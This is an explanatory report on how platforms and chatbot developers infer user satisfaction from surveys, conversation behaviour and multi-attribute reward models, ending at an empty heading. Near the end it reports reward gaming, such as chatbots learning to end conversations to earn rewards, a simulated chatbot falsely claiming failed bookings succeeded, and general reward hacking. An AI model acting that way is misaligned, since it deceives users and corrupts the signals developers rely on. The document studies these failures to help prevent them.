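Another system from Meta uses a question about users' future behavior. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They compared this question with the interest question and with "Was this video worth your time?", using about 199,000 answers from 18 countries.

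When averaged for each user within a type of content, answers to the different questions correlated with each other. Intention to return correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with matching interests. Users answered the questions separately, which should reduce any halo effect, but generous raters could still raise all the correlations.

For motivational and how-to videos, intention to return correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interests (0.55). For topics such as celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interests (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). A general tendency to give high or low ratings should affect both questions similarly, so it doesn't easily explain this reversal. The three questions probably measure partly different things.

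Bakhshi and colleagues then tested whether each answer helped predict if the user would come back the next day. Their basic model already used data on the user's past 28 days, activity that day, the video and the user's reaction to it. The table shows AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen returning user above a randomly chosen one who doesn't return. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

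| Survey answer added to the model | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Intention to return | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only intention to return made a statistically significant difference. This is not very surprising, because the question asks people directly about the behaviour the model is meant to predict. Someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" after almost any video, so the answer helps predict whether they will return but not which video to show them. The larger gain among users with little history fits this explanation, since the basic model has the least information about their habits. It also fits the researchers' view that stated intentions are most useful where behavioural data are scarce.

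To use the question in ranking, they trained a simple model to predict whether a user would answer "likely" or "unlikely", leaving out neutral answers. With p as the predicted probability of a positive answer, the new ranking score is

score = original score + boost − demotion

- boost = a if p is above 0.76, and zero otherwise
- demotion = b × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38, and zero otherwise.

Here are some examples with a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, which are invented values:

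| p | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 0.77 | +0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.04 |
| 0.10 | −0.14 |

The boost is the same for every confident prediction, while the demotion grows as p falls. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that about 80% of the predictions above it would be correct. They accepted 60% for demotions, so users would have wanted more of some of the demoted videos. The penalty is milder than Google's because a video with enough predicted engagement can overcome a demotion, whereas Google's threshold discards all the engagement reward from an item that falls below it.

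In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004% to 0.056%. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, that is about one extra session a year. Likes rose by 0.17% and skips fell by 0.19%. Complaints changed more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. The prediction model's inputs include signs of negative feedback, so ranking on those signs without any survey might have achieved part of this reduction.

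### Prediction and causal effect

The results from the two Meta systems seem to conflict on the interest question. Bakhshi and colleagues found that the answers didn't significantly improve predictions of who would return, but using the same question to rank videos raised retention on Facebook.

Both results can be true because the first is about whether one answer helps to identify the people who will come back, while the second is about whether more people come back when Meta changes what it shows them.

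One reason they can differ is the size of the effect. Suppose 80% of users return the next day, and one well-matched video raises a user's chance of returning by 0.05 percentage points. Bakhshi and colleagues had about 59,000 answers to the interest question. If we used them to compare return rates after matching and non-matching videos, chance would typically move the difference by about 0.3 points, which would hide the effect. Now suppose a live test splits 10 million users into two equal groups and replaces ten poor matches a day with good ones for everyone in one group. If the effects add up, that group's return rate rises by 0.5 points, while chance typically moves the difference between the groups by only about 0.025 points.

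The prediction model's other inputs could also hide a real effect. A well-matched video might lead someone to watch more that day, and the longer session might make them more likely to return. But the basic model already includes the user's activity that day, so the survey answer may add little to the prediction, even if the good match caused the extra activity.

The interest match may not have caused the rise in retention. Meta says its system showed more niche content and less generic popular content. Users might have returned for the variety, or because the videos were better made. The live test shows that the ranking change worked as a whole, but it doesn't isolate which part raised retention.

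Intention to return has the opposite problem. It can predict retention well because it reflects habits that no recommendation will change. Its small gain in the live test suggests that the predictions are of some use in ranking, but no direct evidence shows that they are more useful than predictions of interest. Meta doesn't publish its retention figure for the interest system, and the tests used different ranking changes. A fair comparison would train one model for each question, give all three the same influence on the same ranker, and randomly assign users to them. The comparison would be worth doing because a team that chose its survey question by how well the answers predicted retention might have rejected the interest question.

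### Who answers the survey

All these systems learn from the small minority of users who answer surveys. If those users differ from everyone else, the imputed answers will be biased.

TikTok's approach, described in *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), trains one model on the survey answers and another to predict whether a user who sees a survey will submit it. It weights each answer by 1/P(answer), the inverse of that user's predicted probability of responding, a method called inverse propensity weighting. An answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding counts four times as much as one from someone with a 4% chance.

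In an invented example, a platform shows a survey to 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant ones:

| | Share satisfied | Response rate | Answers | Satisfied answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 90% | 4% | 40 | 36 | 25 |
| Reluctant users | 60% | 1% | 10 | 6 | 100 |

The raw answers give an estimated satisfaction rate of 84% (42 out of 50 people). The weighted answers give the true rate, 75% (1,500 out of 2,000).

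At TikTok, weighting improved the AUC for predicting answers to the satisfaction survey from 0.742 to 0.766. Among the quarter of users least likely to respond, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.855, though the result for this group is presumably based on few answers. In live tests, the share of answers in which users called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%.

TikTok's survey also records more than one dimension. If a user says that a video is unsuitable, a second screen lists possible reasons, such as sexually suggestive, hateful, violent or spammy content. The model predicts each reason separately, and the ranking formula gives each prediction its own weight. TikTok can therefore penalise violent videos more heavily than dull ones, which it couldn't do with a single satisfaction score.

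Weighting works only if the platform can predict from its data how willing people are to respond. Suppose that 1,000 users look identical in the data and half of them are satisfied. If satisfied users respond 3% of the time and dissatisfied ones 1%, the platform gets 15 satisfied answers and 5 dissatisfied ones. It predicts the same 2% response rate for everyone, so it gives every answer the same weight, and its estimate of the share of satisfied users stays at 75% instead of the true 50%. Google's earlier research did find that satisfied users are more likely to respond.

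Bakhshi and colleagues also weight survey answers by users' demographics, activity levels and time on the platform. This corrects for which kinds of people respond, but not for their moods when they respond. The survey avoids one source of bias by appearing after skipped videos as well as watched ones. At Google, counting unsatisfied answers several times doesn't remove nonresponse bias either, because the developers then rescale the predictions to match the answers they received. If those answers are too positive, too many items will exceed the 0.75 threshold.

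Some errors remain even if everyone responds. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer at random, and weights based on response rates can't correct for that.

### Is retention a kind of satisfaction?

Several of these companies treat higher retention as evidence that their surveys capture something important, but the effects they report are small. Kuaishou's measure of how much users return over seven days rose by about 0.04%. At TikTok, a better architecture for the survey model raised long-term retention by 0.01%. It is hard to raise retention much by adding one signal to a ranker that engineers have tuned for years, and small percentages can matter to a platform with a billion users. But a typical user wouldn't notice the difference, and effects this small are easier to produce by chance, especially when a company tests many changes.

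Platforms have good reason to use retention as a measure of satisfaction. Someone who regrets an evening on an app can stay away the next day, so returning is a more considered choice than watching one more video. In the live test of the return question, sessions rose and complaints fell, so the extra visits don't seem to have come from showing people more objectionable content.

However, retention is also a business goal. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) points out that higher retention usually gives a platform more advertising space to sell. A company would want people to return even if the visits weren't good for them. People also return for reasons other than satisfaction, such as habit or having friends on the app. A satisfied user might even have less reason to come back, for example after finding the repair video they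 needed.

Return visits can also fail to reflect a large fall in value. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive choices, for example, the value of a session can drop from 10 to 1 without the platform losing any visits.

The return question combines the two ideas, since it asks about one video but measures the answer by its effect on platform use. A 2025 preprint of *Retentive Relevance* presented the question as a way to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The published version claims only that it predicts next-day return, which the evidence supports, and says that the results don't establish longer-run value to users. To show that the new ranking made users more satisfied, the researchers would also need to ask users in both groups of the live test a question other than whether they planned to return.

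## What can be learned from a conversation beyond a thumbs-up or thumbs-down?

Even without a survey or rating button, people often react to a chatbot by thanking it, correcting it, rephrasing the question, leaving abruptly or explaining what was wrong. Developers can use these reactions to estimate satisfaction in conversations that nobody rated, which is another form of satisfaction imputation.

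Most reactions are harder to interpret than a star rating, because they have more than one plausible cause:

| Reaction | If the answer helped | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | The problem is solved | The user is leaving politely |
| Rephrased question | The user is refining a good result | The answer missed the point |
| Correction | The user thinks the answer is worth fixing | The answer contains a mistake |
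| Follow-up question | The answer made the user curious | The answer left something out |
| Leaving | The user has what they need | The user gave up |
| Written complaint | Only one detail needs changing | The whole answer is unusable |

A developer could give each type of reaction a fixed score, such as +1 for thanks. This takes almost no computation, but every follow-up question gets the same score. Alternatively, a language model could interpret each reaction in context.

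### Learning a rubric from rated conversations

Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, take the second approach with a method called SPUR. It scores conversations against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Experts often write rubrics by hand, but SPUR has OpenAI's GPT-4 derive one from conversations that users have already rated:

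1. **Extraction.** GPT-4 reads a conversation along with its thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and lists up to three ways in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. **Summarisation.** GPT-4 condenses the signs of satisfaction into ten items. It works through them in batches and carries the current list into the next batch, so it can draw on more conversations than it could read at once. It then does the same for dissatisfaction.
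3. **Scoring.** For each new conversation, GPT-4 decides which of the 20 patterns are present. An absent pattern scores 0, and a present one scores from 1 to 10 according to how much it probably affected the user's satisfaction.

The overall score is the sum of the ten satisfaction items minus the sum of the ten dissatisfaction items. Suppose a user tells the film assistant, "Thanks, but that's the second war film, and I asked for a comedy." GPT-4 might give 3 for gratitude, 8 for repetition and 7 for irrelevant information, for a total of −12. A thumbs-down would also record that the user was dissatisfied, but not that the reasons were repetition and irrelevant information.

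SPUR produces a reward vector with 20 scores and combines them with equal weights. But the scores don't correspond to 20 dimensions of satisfaction. "Complex answer" and "irrelevant information" describe faults in a reply, while "gratitude" describes a reaction that could follow a relevant reply, a quick one or a flattering one.

Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on 50,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and on three smaller collections of task-oriented dialogues, including the ReDial film conversations. It learned its rubric from 400 Copilot conversations and from fewer than 100 in each of the other collections. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged across satisfied and dissatisfied conversations and weighted by the number of conversations in each group.

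| Method | Copilot | MWOZ (bookings) | SGD (various tasks) | ReDial (films) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4 without a rubric | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| Linear model using text embeddings | 73.3 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| Reward model for chatbots | 52.7 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 48.2 |

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With 400 examples, a simple model using embeddings came within about two points of SPUR, so the rubric's accuracy advantage matters mainly when ratings are scarce. In another test with up to 90,000 rated conversations, adding the rubric scores to the embeddings worked better than SPUR alone.

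Lin and colleagues suggest that the reward model did badly because it learned from people who weren't in the conversations. That is plausible because outside annotators often misjudge users, but the researchers tried only one small public reward model. Only the Copilot results use thumbs ratings from users. The labels for the other three collections came from earlier research.

The rubrics also differed between systems. For the booking system, signs of dissatisfaction included failed bookings and false confirmations, which don't appear in the Copilot rubric. Using a rubric learned from the matching dataset instead of the Copilot rubric raised F1 by 13% on average. A general list of what users want from chatbots may therefore miss much of what matters in a particular product.

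Lin and colleagues trained small classifiers to reproduce GPT-4's answers for two of 20 patterns, because asking GPT-4 about all 20 was too expensive for a service with billions of conversations. The classifiers had an AUC of 0.975 for gratitude and 0.916 for negative feedback. During a week of live use, users gave relatively more praise through the thumbs buttons and more criticism in their messages, so a developer who looked only at thumbs would underestimate how often people complain.

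These accuracies date from 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. But understanding the text better can't reveal reactions that users never put into words, and later work has looked for evidence outside the text.

### The path a conversation takes

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) tests how well the shape of a conversation predicts satisfaction. Its method, TRACE, converts each turn into an embedding, so the conversation becomes a path through a space of meanings. TRACE measures properties of this path, such as how often the chatbot returns to nearly the same point, how sharply the user changes direction, and how far the discussion drifts from the user's goal. It also uses the timing of the turns.

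In one example, a user wants to chat about a television programme. The assistant names the show correctly but gets the episode wrong, then apologises twice in similar words. The user gives up and asks about a bottle of tea tree oil. On the path, the apologies appear as two nearby points and the change of subject as a long jump.

The data came from about 2,100 conversations in which paid participants used an assistant for a wide range of tasks and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the rating from the path. They then checked how often each method scored the higher-rated conversation higher in 5,423 pairs with different ratings. They tested only on users whose ratings weren't in the training data.

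| Evidence used | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| Path and timing (TRACE) | 68.20% |
| Full transcript, read by a language model | 70.04% |
| Both | 80.17% |

The difference in accuracy between TRACE and the language model is not statistically significant, but the combination is clearly better than either alone. The two methods disagreed on 38.7% of pairs, so exactly one was right on those. Given their accuracies, both were right on roughly half of the pairs and both were wrong on 11%. Two methods with these accuracies and unrelated errors would disagree on about 43% of pairs, so their errors are close to unrelated, which leaves a lot of room for one method to correct the other.

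TRACE scored 74.4% on creative tasks, compared with 67.5% for the transcript. The transcript did better on accessibility support, 75.1% to 70.6%, perhaps because those users said more explicitly whether they had got what they needed.

The comparison favours TRACE in one respect, because its random forest trained on other participants' ratings while the language model received only a carefully revised prompt. Part of the ten-point gain from combining the two may therefore come from learning how these participants used the rating scale. Training a transcript model on the same ratings would make the comparison fairer. Participants also wrote down their goals, which ordinary users rarely do, so a deployed system would probably have to infer those goals from the first message.

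Some of the patterns depend on the task. Drifting away from the goal was a bad sign in troubleshooting, but the researchers learned little about brainstorming from efficiency measures like this one. A reward that penalised every detour would therefore suit troubleshooting but might make brainstorming worse.

### Interpreting clicks below an AI summary

Search engines increasingly place an AI-written summary, or AI overview, above their ordinary results. Users don't usually reply to it, so most of the evidence of their satisfaction comes from what they do next. Traditional search engines treat a long visit to a page as a good sign. When the page is listed below an AI overview, a long visit could mean that the overview was inadequate or that it made the user curious.

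*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents STaRS, a method that uses a language model to infer a user's satisfaction from their actions. The model receives the query, the overview, the text of pages the user saw or opened, and a written description of each action. The actions are looking at the overview, looking at other results, clicking on them and searching again. The model writes an interpretation of each action and marks it as positive, negative or neutral. It then gives a reason for the user's overall satisfaction and predicts a rating from 1 to 5.

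The researchers train the model with reinforcement learning. If the reward depended only on the final rating, a model that misread every click could still earn full marks by luck. They therefore also reward correct interpretations, which requires some reference answers. They produce these as follows:

1. A stronger language model interprets the same search several times. The researchers keep only the attempts that predict the user's real rating.
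2. For each action, they keep the interpretation (positive, negative or neutral) that more than half of those attempts share.
3. They remove one action at a time and have the stronger model predict the rating again. An action stays in the reference set only if removing it changes the average prediction by at least one point and its interpretation isn't neutral.

The reward for a readable answer is

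a × (1 − |predicted rating − user's rating| / 4) + b × (share of reference interpretations matched),

where a and b are weights. An answer that the software can't parse gets −1.

For example, suppose a user rates an overview 2 after opening a government website and searching again with more specific words. The reference set lists both actions as negative. One attempt interprets both correctly but predicts a rating of 3, and another interprets both as curiosity but predicts 2. With a = b = 1, the first earns 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 and the second earns 1 + 0 = 1, so the attempt with better reasoning earns more despite its worse prediction.

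The third step, which Wang and colleagues call counterfactual, tests what the stronger model's prediction depends on, not what would have changed the user's mind. The reference answers only have to match the user's rating, so if the stronger model consistently predicts the right rating from a mistaken explanation of a click, the smaller model learns the mistake.

The main test used 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine, with ratings from a pop-up survey. The researchers held back 1,318 for testing.

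| Method | Uses behaviour | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaRS | Yes | 0.464 | 1.08 points |
| Gradient-boosted decision trees | Yes | 0.405 | 1.23 points |
| Best language model without behaviour | No | 0.369 | 1.43 points |

Removing the third training step lowered the correlation to 0.427, and removing all rewards for interpretations lowered it to 0.411. A laboratory study with 31 people produced too few ratings for reinforcement learning, so a large model followed the same reasoning procedure without it. That model reached a correlation of 0.405, compared with 0.331 for the best competing method.

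With a correlation of 0.464, the predictions account for only about 22% of the variation in ratings, and their average error of more than a point is large on a five-point scale. They are better suited to comparing two versions of an overview across many searches than to judging a single overview.

In the same study, four automated measures of faithfulness, which check whether an overview's claims are supported by its sources, had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.08 with users' satisfaction. A language model's judgement of correctness correlated more strongly, at 0.29. The faithfulness measures may be inaccurate, or nearly all the overviews may have been faithful. But users also can't easily spot unsupported claims, so training a policy only on predicted satisfaction might do little to prevent them.

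### Turning a follow-up message into training data

A user's follow-up message sometimes shows what a better reply would have looked like, which a score for the whole conversation doesn't. Suppose a user asks for a brief summary, gets 600 words and writes, "Much shorter, please." A developer can have a language model shorten the reply, then record the shorter version as preferred to the original for the same request. This gives an ordinary preference pair, except that the user has supplied the reason for the preference.

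The rewritten reply uses information that the first reply lacked. If the user rejects a film with "I've seen that one", a different film is better for that user but isn't generally a better answer to the original request. Training on this pair of replies could make the policy less likely to recommend the first film to anyone. It would be more useful for the policy to learn to ask what the user has already seen, or to remember it next time. Developers therefore have to separate faults that the policy could have avoided from complaints that add new information. They also have to check that corrections are accurate, since rewriting a true answer to satisfy a mistaken user would train the policy to be sycophantic.

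One way to limit this damage is to keep each user's feedback out of the shared model. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, store preferences as short notes, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". Each user also has a list of numbers that influences which notes the chatbot sees. The user's next message then updates that list:

- Words such as "thanks" and "continue" give a reward r of up to +1, and words such as "incorrect" and "redo" give −1.
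- If the next message is about a very different subject, the system shrinks the reward, because the message may not be a reaction to the last answer at all.
- The system multiplies the difference between r and the user's average reward, b, by a factor g, which estimates how far the choice of notes was responsible.

The size of the update is proportional to g × (r − b), where r is the reward inferred from the user's message, b is that user's average reward, and g is higher when the search for stored notes is more likely to be at fault. Suppose a user whose average reward is 0.2 writes "redo", which has a reward of −1. If the system had found a relevant note, the fault probably lies in how the chatbot wrote the answer, so g is 0.2 and the product is −0.24. If no stored note was close to the question, g is 0.9 and the product is −1.08. Without g, the numbers representing users grew too large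 and drifted in the wrong direction.

In tests on mathematics and coding, the system completed about as many tasks as a strong alternative that writes notes after each session, but it ran out of time less often and required less effort from users. Measuring task success alone would not have shown this benefit. However, language models simulated the users. Real people are less predictable, and a keyword list would probably score sarcasm such as "thanks for nothing" as praise.

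### Preferences in the user's own words

Users can also describe their tastes before a recommendation goes wrong. The usual alternative, collaborative filtering, predicts what someone will like from the behaviour of people with similar histories, so it has little to work with when a user is new. A newcomer who writes "I love slow thrillers but can't stand gore" has separately stated two preferences that would take many clicks to infer.

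*Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) found that recommendations based on such descriptions could compete with collaborative filtering for nearly new users. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared text with interaction data as users' histories grew. Predictions from written profiles were much better than those from collaborative filtering for new users and remained competitive for users with longer histories. Combining the two kinds of data with a third, described below, gave the best results, so text and behaviour each contain information the other lacks.

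The third kind of data was a table of features that a language model extracted from the profiles. It kept most of the text's predictive value. A reward model developer could inspect and adjust separate entries for, say, pace and violence more easily than a paragraph of prose. The entries could also supply the user-specific part of a reward, which the standard r(x, y) leaves out.

People also write about their tastes in reviews. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025) found that a language model predicted users' ratings more accurately when its prompt included reviews they had written.

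Large platforms have started to accept written requests. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reported that in October 2026 Meta introduced Facebook controls that let users add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. Recommendations can change within the same session. However, Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, writes that Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals. Trattner asks what happens when someone's later behaviour contradicts a request.

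The effect of a user's request depends on how the platform combines it with viewing behaviour. Suppose a request for fewer disaster videos subtracts 2 points from the score of every such video, and each one the user watches adds 0.5. Watching four videos cancels the request, even if the user watched them out of anxiety or to check whether a story was true. Trattner argues that an explicit removal should last for its stated duration unless the user changes it, while a softer request to "show less" can adapt to behaviour.

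It seems right to treat a request to remove certain items differently from a softer preference. A weighted sum can't guarantee that those items stay out, so a removal has to act as a rule that excludes them before the ranking starts. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) takes the softer approach, ranking items using both written requests and engagement signals. This keeps the benefits of engagement data, but the developer still has to decide how much a request counts.

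### Users who say nothing

Not everyone writes feedback, so measured satisfaction can depend on how a developer treats silence. In the Google coding logs, 7% of turns were negative and 1% were positive. Counting only those turns would suggest that users are satisfied one time in eight, while counting silence as satisfaction would raise the figure to 93%.

A study of Amazon's Alexa gives some reason to interpret users' silence as a sign of satisfaction. In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020), Park, Yuan and colleagues had Alexa ask a small sample of users, "Did I answer your question?" In a set of 7,447 such exchanges, about 35% of the responses were neither yes nor no, and silence was the most common of these. Annotators judged that most of the silent users had had a satisfactory experience.

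Alexa didn't ask for feedback from users who interrupted it or told it to stop. Those users were especially likely to be dissatisfied, so the answers it did collect leaned positive. Annotators agreed with 97.4% of the users who said yes or no, but Park and colleagues attribute this high agreement partly to that imbalance.

One method for estimating users' satisfaction with Alexa uses the user's own answer if there is one. Otherwise it uses a model trained on other users' answers, provided that the model is confident and Alexa could have asked in that situation. In the remaining cases it uses a model trained on annotators' judgements. The combination found 60% of unsatisfactory exchanges, compared with 47% for the annotator-based model alone, and the exchanges it flagged were slightly more likely to be unsatisfactory.

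Silence may mean something different when a person types to a chatbot. Someone who asks for the weather and hears it has no reason to continue, but someone who stops halfway through planning a holiday may have given up. A model trained on one product could misread silence in the other, much as the Copilot rubric misread booking conversations.

### Privacy

All of these methods require the developer to examine conversations or behaviour that users may consider private. Lin and colleagues removed personal information before analysing the Copilot data and restricted access to it. Gooding and Grefenstette describe TRACE as privacy-preserving because its reward model uses only timings and relationships between embeddings. This reduces what the reward model needs to store, but another part of the system must still process the text to produce the embeddings.

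Written profiles can reveal a lot to anyone who obtains them, but users can read and correct them much more easily than a list of numbers. Some requests are public from the start. On Meta's social network Threads, users can ask for more or less of a subject by typing "Dear Algo" in a public post (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). Someone who wants to stop seeing posts about an illness or a divorce may not want to say so publicly.

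### Learning to produce the signals

The accuracy figures for SPUR, TRACE and STaRS come from past conversations and searches. Wang and colleagues did not train an overview system on predicted satisfaction, leaving that for future work. At Meta, predicted hearts also tracked users' reactions closely, but they stopped doing so when researchers trained a chatbot to increase them and it learned to say goodbye.

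Several of the new signals could fail in the same way. The rubric that SPUR learned for the booking system lists "farewell" as a sign of satisfaction. The Copilot rubric lists "personal details", presumably because people share more when a conversation is going well. A chatbot trained on these scores could learn to end conversations early or ask for information it doesn't need. In the TRACE data, each additional turn was associated with slightly lower satisfaction, so a reward based on that pattern could discourage clarifying questions, even those that would have led to a better answer.

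A policy can avoid complaints by hiding its mistakes as well as by making fewer of them. Complaints are therefore a less safe basis for a reward than they may look, even though few chatbots would benefit from provoking them. "False confirmation" counts against the booking system only if the user notices it during the conversation. The chatbot that learned in simulation to claim that failed bookings had succeeded would have scored well on such a rubric, because its users had nothing to complain about yet. To catch this, a developer has to check the booking itself and score accuracy separately from the user's reaction.

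## How do reward models score several qualities of a chatbot's answer?

Users don't react to mistakes they haven't noticed, so developers also need ratings from people or models that check replies more carefully. If the ratings cover several qualities, such as correctness and safety, a reward model can learn to predict a reward vector, with a score for each quality, instead of a single score.

### From one preference score to attribute ratings

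In 2022 Anthropic collected separate preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. In 2023 Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

The HelpSteer dataset, also from 2023, divides quality more finely. About 200 annotators in the United States rated replies from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A later version, HelpSteer2, has about 20,000 rated replies. UltraFeedback has 240,000, because GPT-4 rated them instead of people.

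Developers often convert such ratings into preference pairs. This discards information, because a pair of replies rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3 (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*).

### ArmoRM: separate scores with weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang and colleagues built, learns from the ratings themselves. It scores a reply in three steps:

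1. **Attribute scores.** A language model with 8 billion parameters, already trained as an ordinary reward model, turns the prompt and reply into a list of numbers, or features. Nineteen weighted sums of these features give 19 attribute scores. The researchers fit the sums to ratings from eight datasets, which they first rescale to run from 0 to 1. Most replies have ratings for only a few attributes, and training ignores the missing ones.
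2. **Length correction.** Most of the attribute scores rise with verbosity, so a policy could raise nearly all of them by writing more. ArmoRM replaces each score r with r − λ × (verbosity score). The researchers choose λ separately for each attribute so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback replies.
3. **Weights.** A small neural network called the gate takes the features of the prompt and produces 19 weights, none negative, that sum to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. The researchers train the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula and leave everything else fixed.

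In an invented example with only three weighted attributes, one user asks a medical question and another asks for a short story. Each gets two replies, A and B, and the attribute scores are the same in both cases. λ is 0.25 for correctness and for instruction following, and 0 for safety.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Correctness, before and after correction | 0.9 → 0.8 | 0.6 → 0.4 |
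| Instruction following, before and after | 0.6 → 0.5 | 1.0 → 0.8 |
| Safety, before and after | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| **Total for the medical question** (weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | **0.77** | **0.60** |
| **Total for the story** (weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | **0.57** | **0.76** |

Reply A scores higher for the medical question, and reply B scores higher for the story. The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so the wording of a reply can't raise its score by changing the weights.

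On RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it started from. A model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM's biggest gains were in difficult chat comparisons (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while its score on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 99.4 to 96.9.

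The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separate scores, because ArmoRM also had more training, including 80,000 pairs from a dataset on mathematical reasoning. A fairer baseline would be a single-score model trained on the same data. Wang and colleagues didn't use ArmoRM to train a chatbot, so the benchmark measures only how well it judges existing replies.

The length correction also has a drawback, because some replies are better for being long, and users complain about replies that are too short as well. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) treat length as useful evidence and give reward models four extra inputs: the reply's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. With these inputs, the AUC for predicting people's choices rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. However, a reward model that uses length may predict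 choices better but be a worse training target.

Wang and colleagues hoped that separate scores would let developers see why a reply scored well, but their own demonstration raises doubts about this. In a blog post with example code, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) score a reply to the question "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?" The predicted HelpSteer ratings are reasonable, each within about 0.7 points of the annotators' rating. But the largest weight in the total, 0.199, goes to "code-complexity". The ratings for that attribute came only from coding tasks, so it is unclear what a high score means for a list of synonyms. The gate learns whichever weights best predict people's choices, and its training doesn't require those weights to make sense given the attributes' names.

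### Learning from preference pairs and ratings together

Preference pairs are much easier to collect than careful attribute ratings, so models trained only on attributes tend to be weaker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one model on both. A shared language model produces the features, one output gives a preference score, and a second gives the attribute scores. Training minimises

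average of log(1 + e^(−gap)) over the preference pairs + average squared error over the rated replies,

where the first term is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, applied to the gap in preference scores. The pairs and the rated replies can come from different datasets. The developer can then use the preference score, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of the two.

The main purpose is to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without giving better replies. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained only on chosen and rejected labels misses fine differences in quality, which a policy can exploit. Predicting attributes forces the shared features to represent those differences, so the preference score should improve as well. Their first theorem says that once both outputs are fully trained,

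average attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε.

For example, if c is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, a reply with a preference score of 2 must have an average attribute score of at least 0.8. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the attribute ratings generally rise with the preference score.

This guarantee only sets a minimum for the average, so high coherence could make up for low correctness. The assumptions also allow c to be zero, in which case a higher preference score does not raise that minimum. Both sides of the inequality are outputs of the same model, so a reply that exploits an error in the shared features could get high scores on both.

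The experiments give better support. The table shows RewardBench scores for a model with 2 billion parameters.

| Training data | Score used | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | Preference score | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | Average of attributes | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | Preference score | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | Average of attributes | 50.6 | 63.6 |

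Joint training improved both outputs, but the preference score beat the attribute average in every comparison. This may be partly because HelpSteer2 rates verbosity, so longer answers get a higher plain average. Adding a gate like ArmoRM's worked much better. With the gate, an 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's RewardBench average of 90.4, which leaves out one category, although ArmoRM had trained on about 29 times as many attribute ratings.

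Zhang and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies and to select the best of up to 405 replies. They checked the results with a larger "gold" reward model that wasn't used to train the policies. When the policy trained on an ordinary preference score, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the preference score kept rising. With the jointly trained model, the gold score kept rising. Averaging two separately trained models was less reliable, and it did worse than the preference score alone at selecting replies.

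The gold model was trained on preference pairs and gives one overall score. The results are therefore good evidence that attribute ratings make a preference score harder to exploit, but they don't show whether each attribute improved. In these tests, the ratings were at least as useful for training a better single score as for producing a reward vector.

### Which qualities reward models miss

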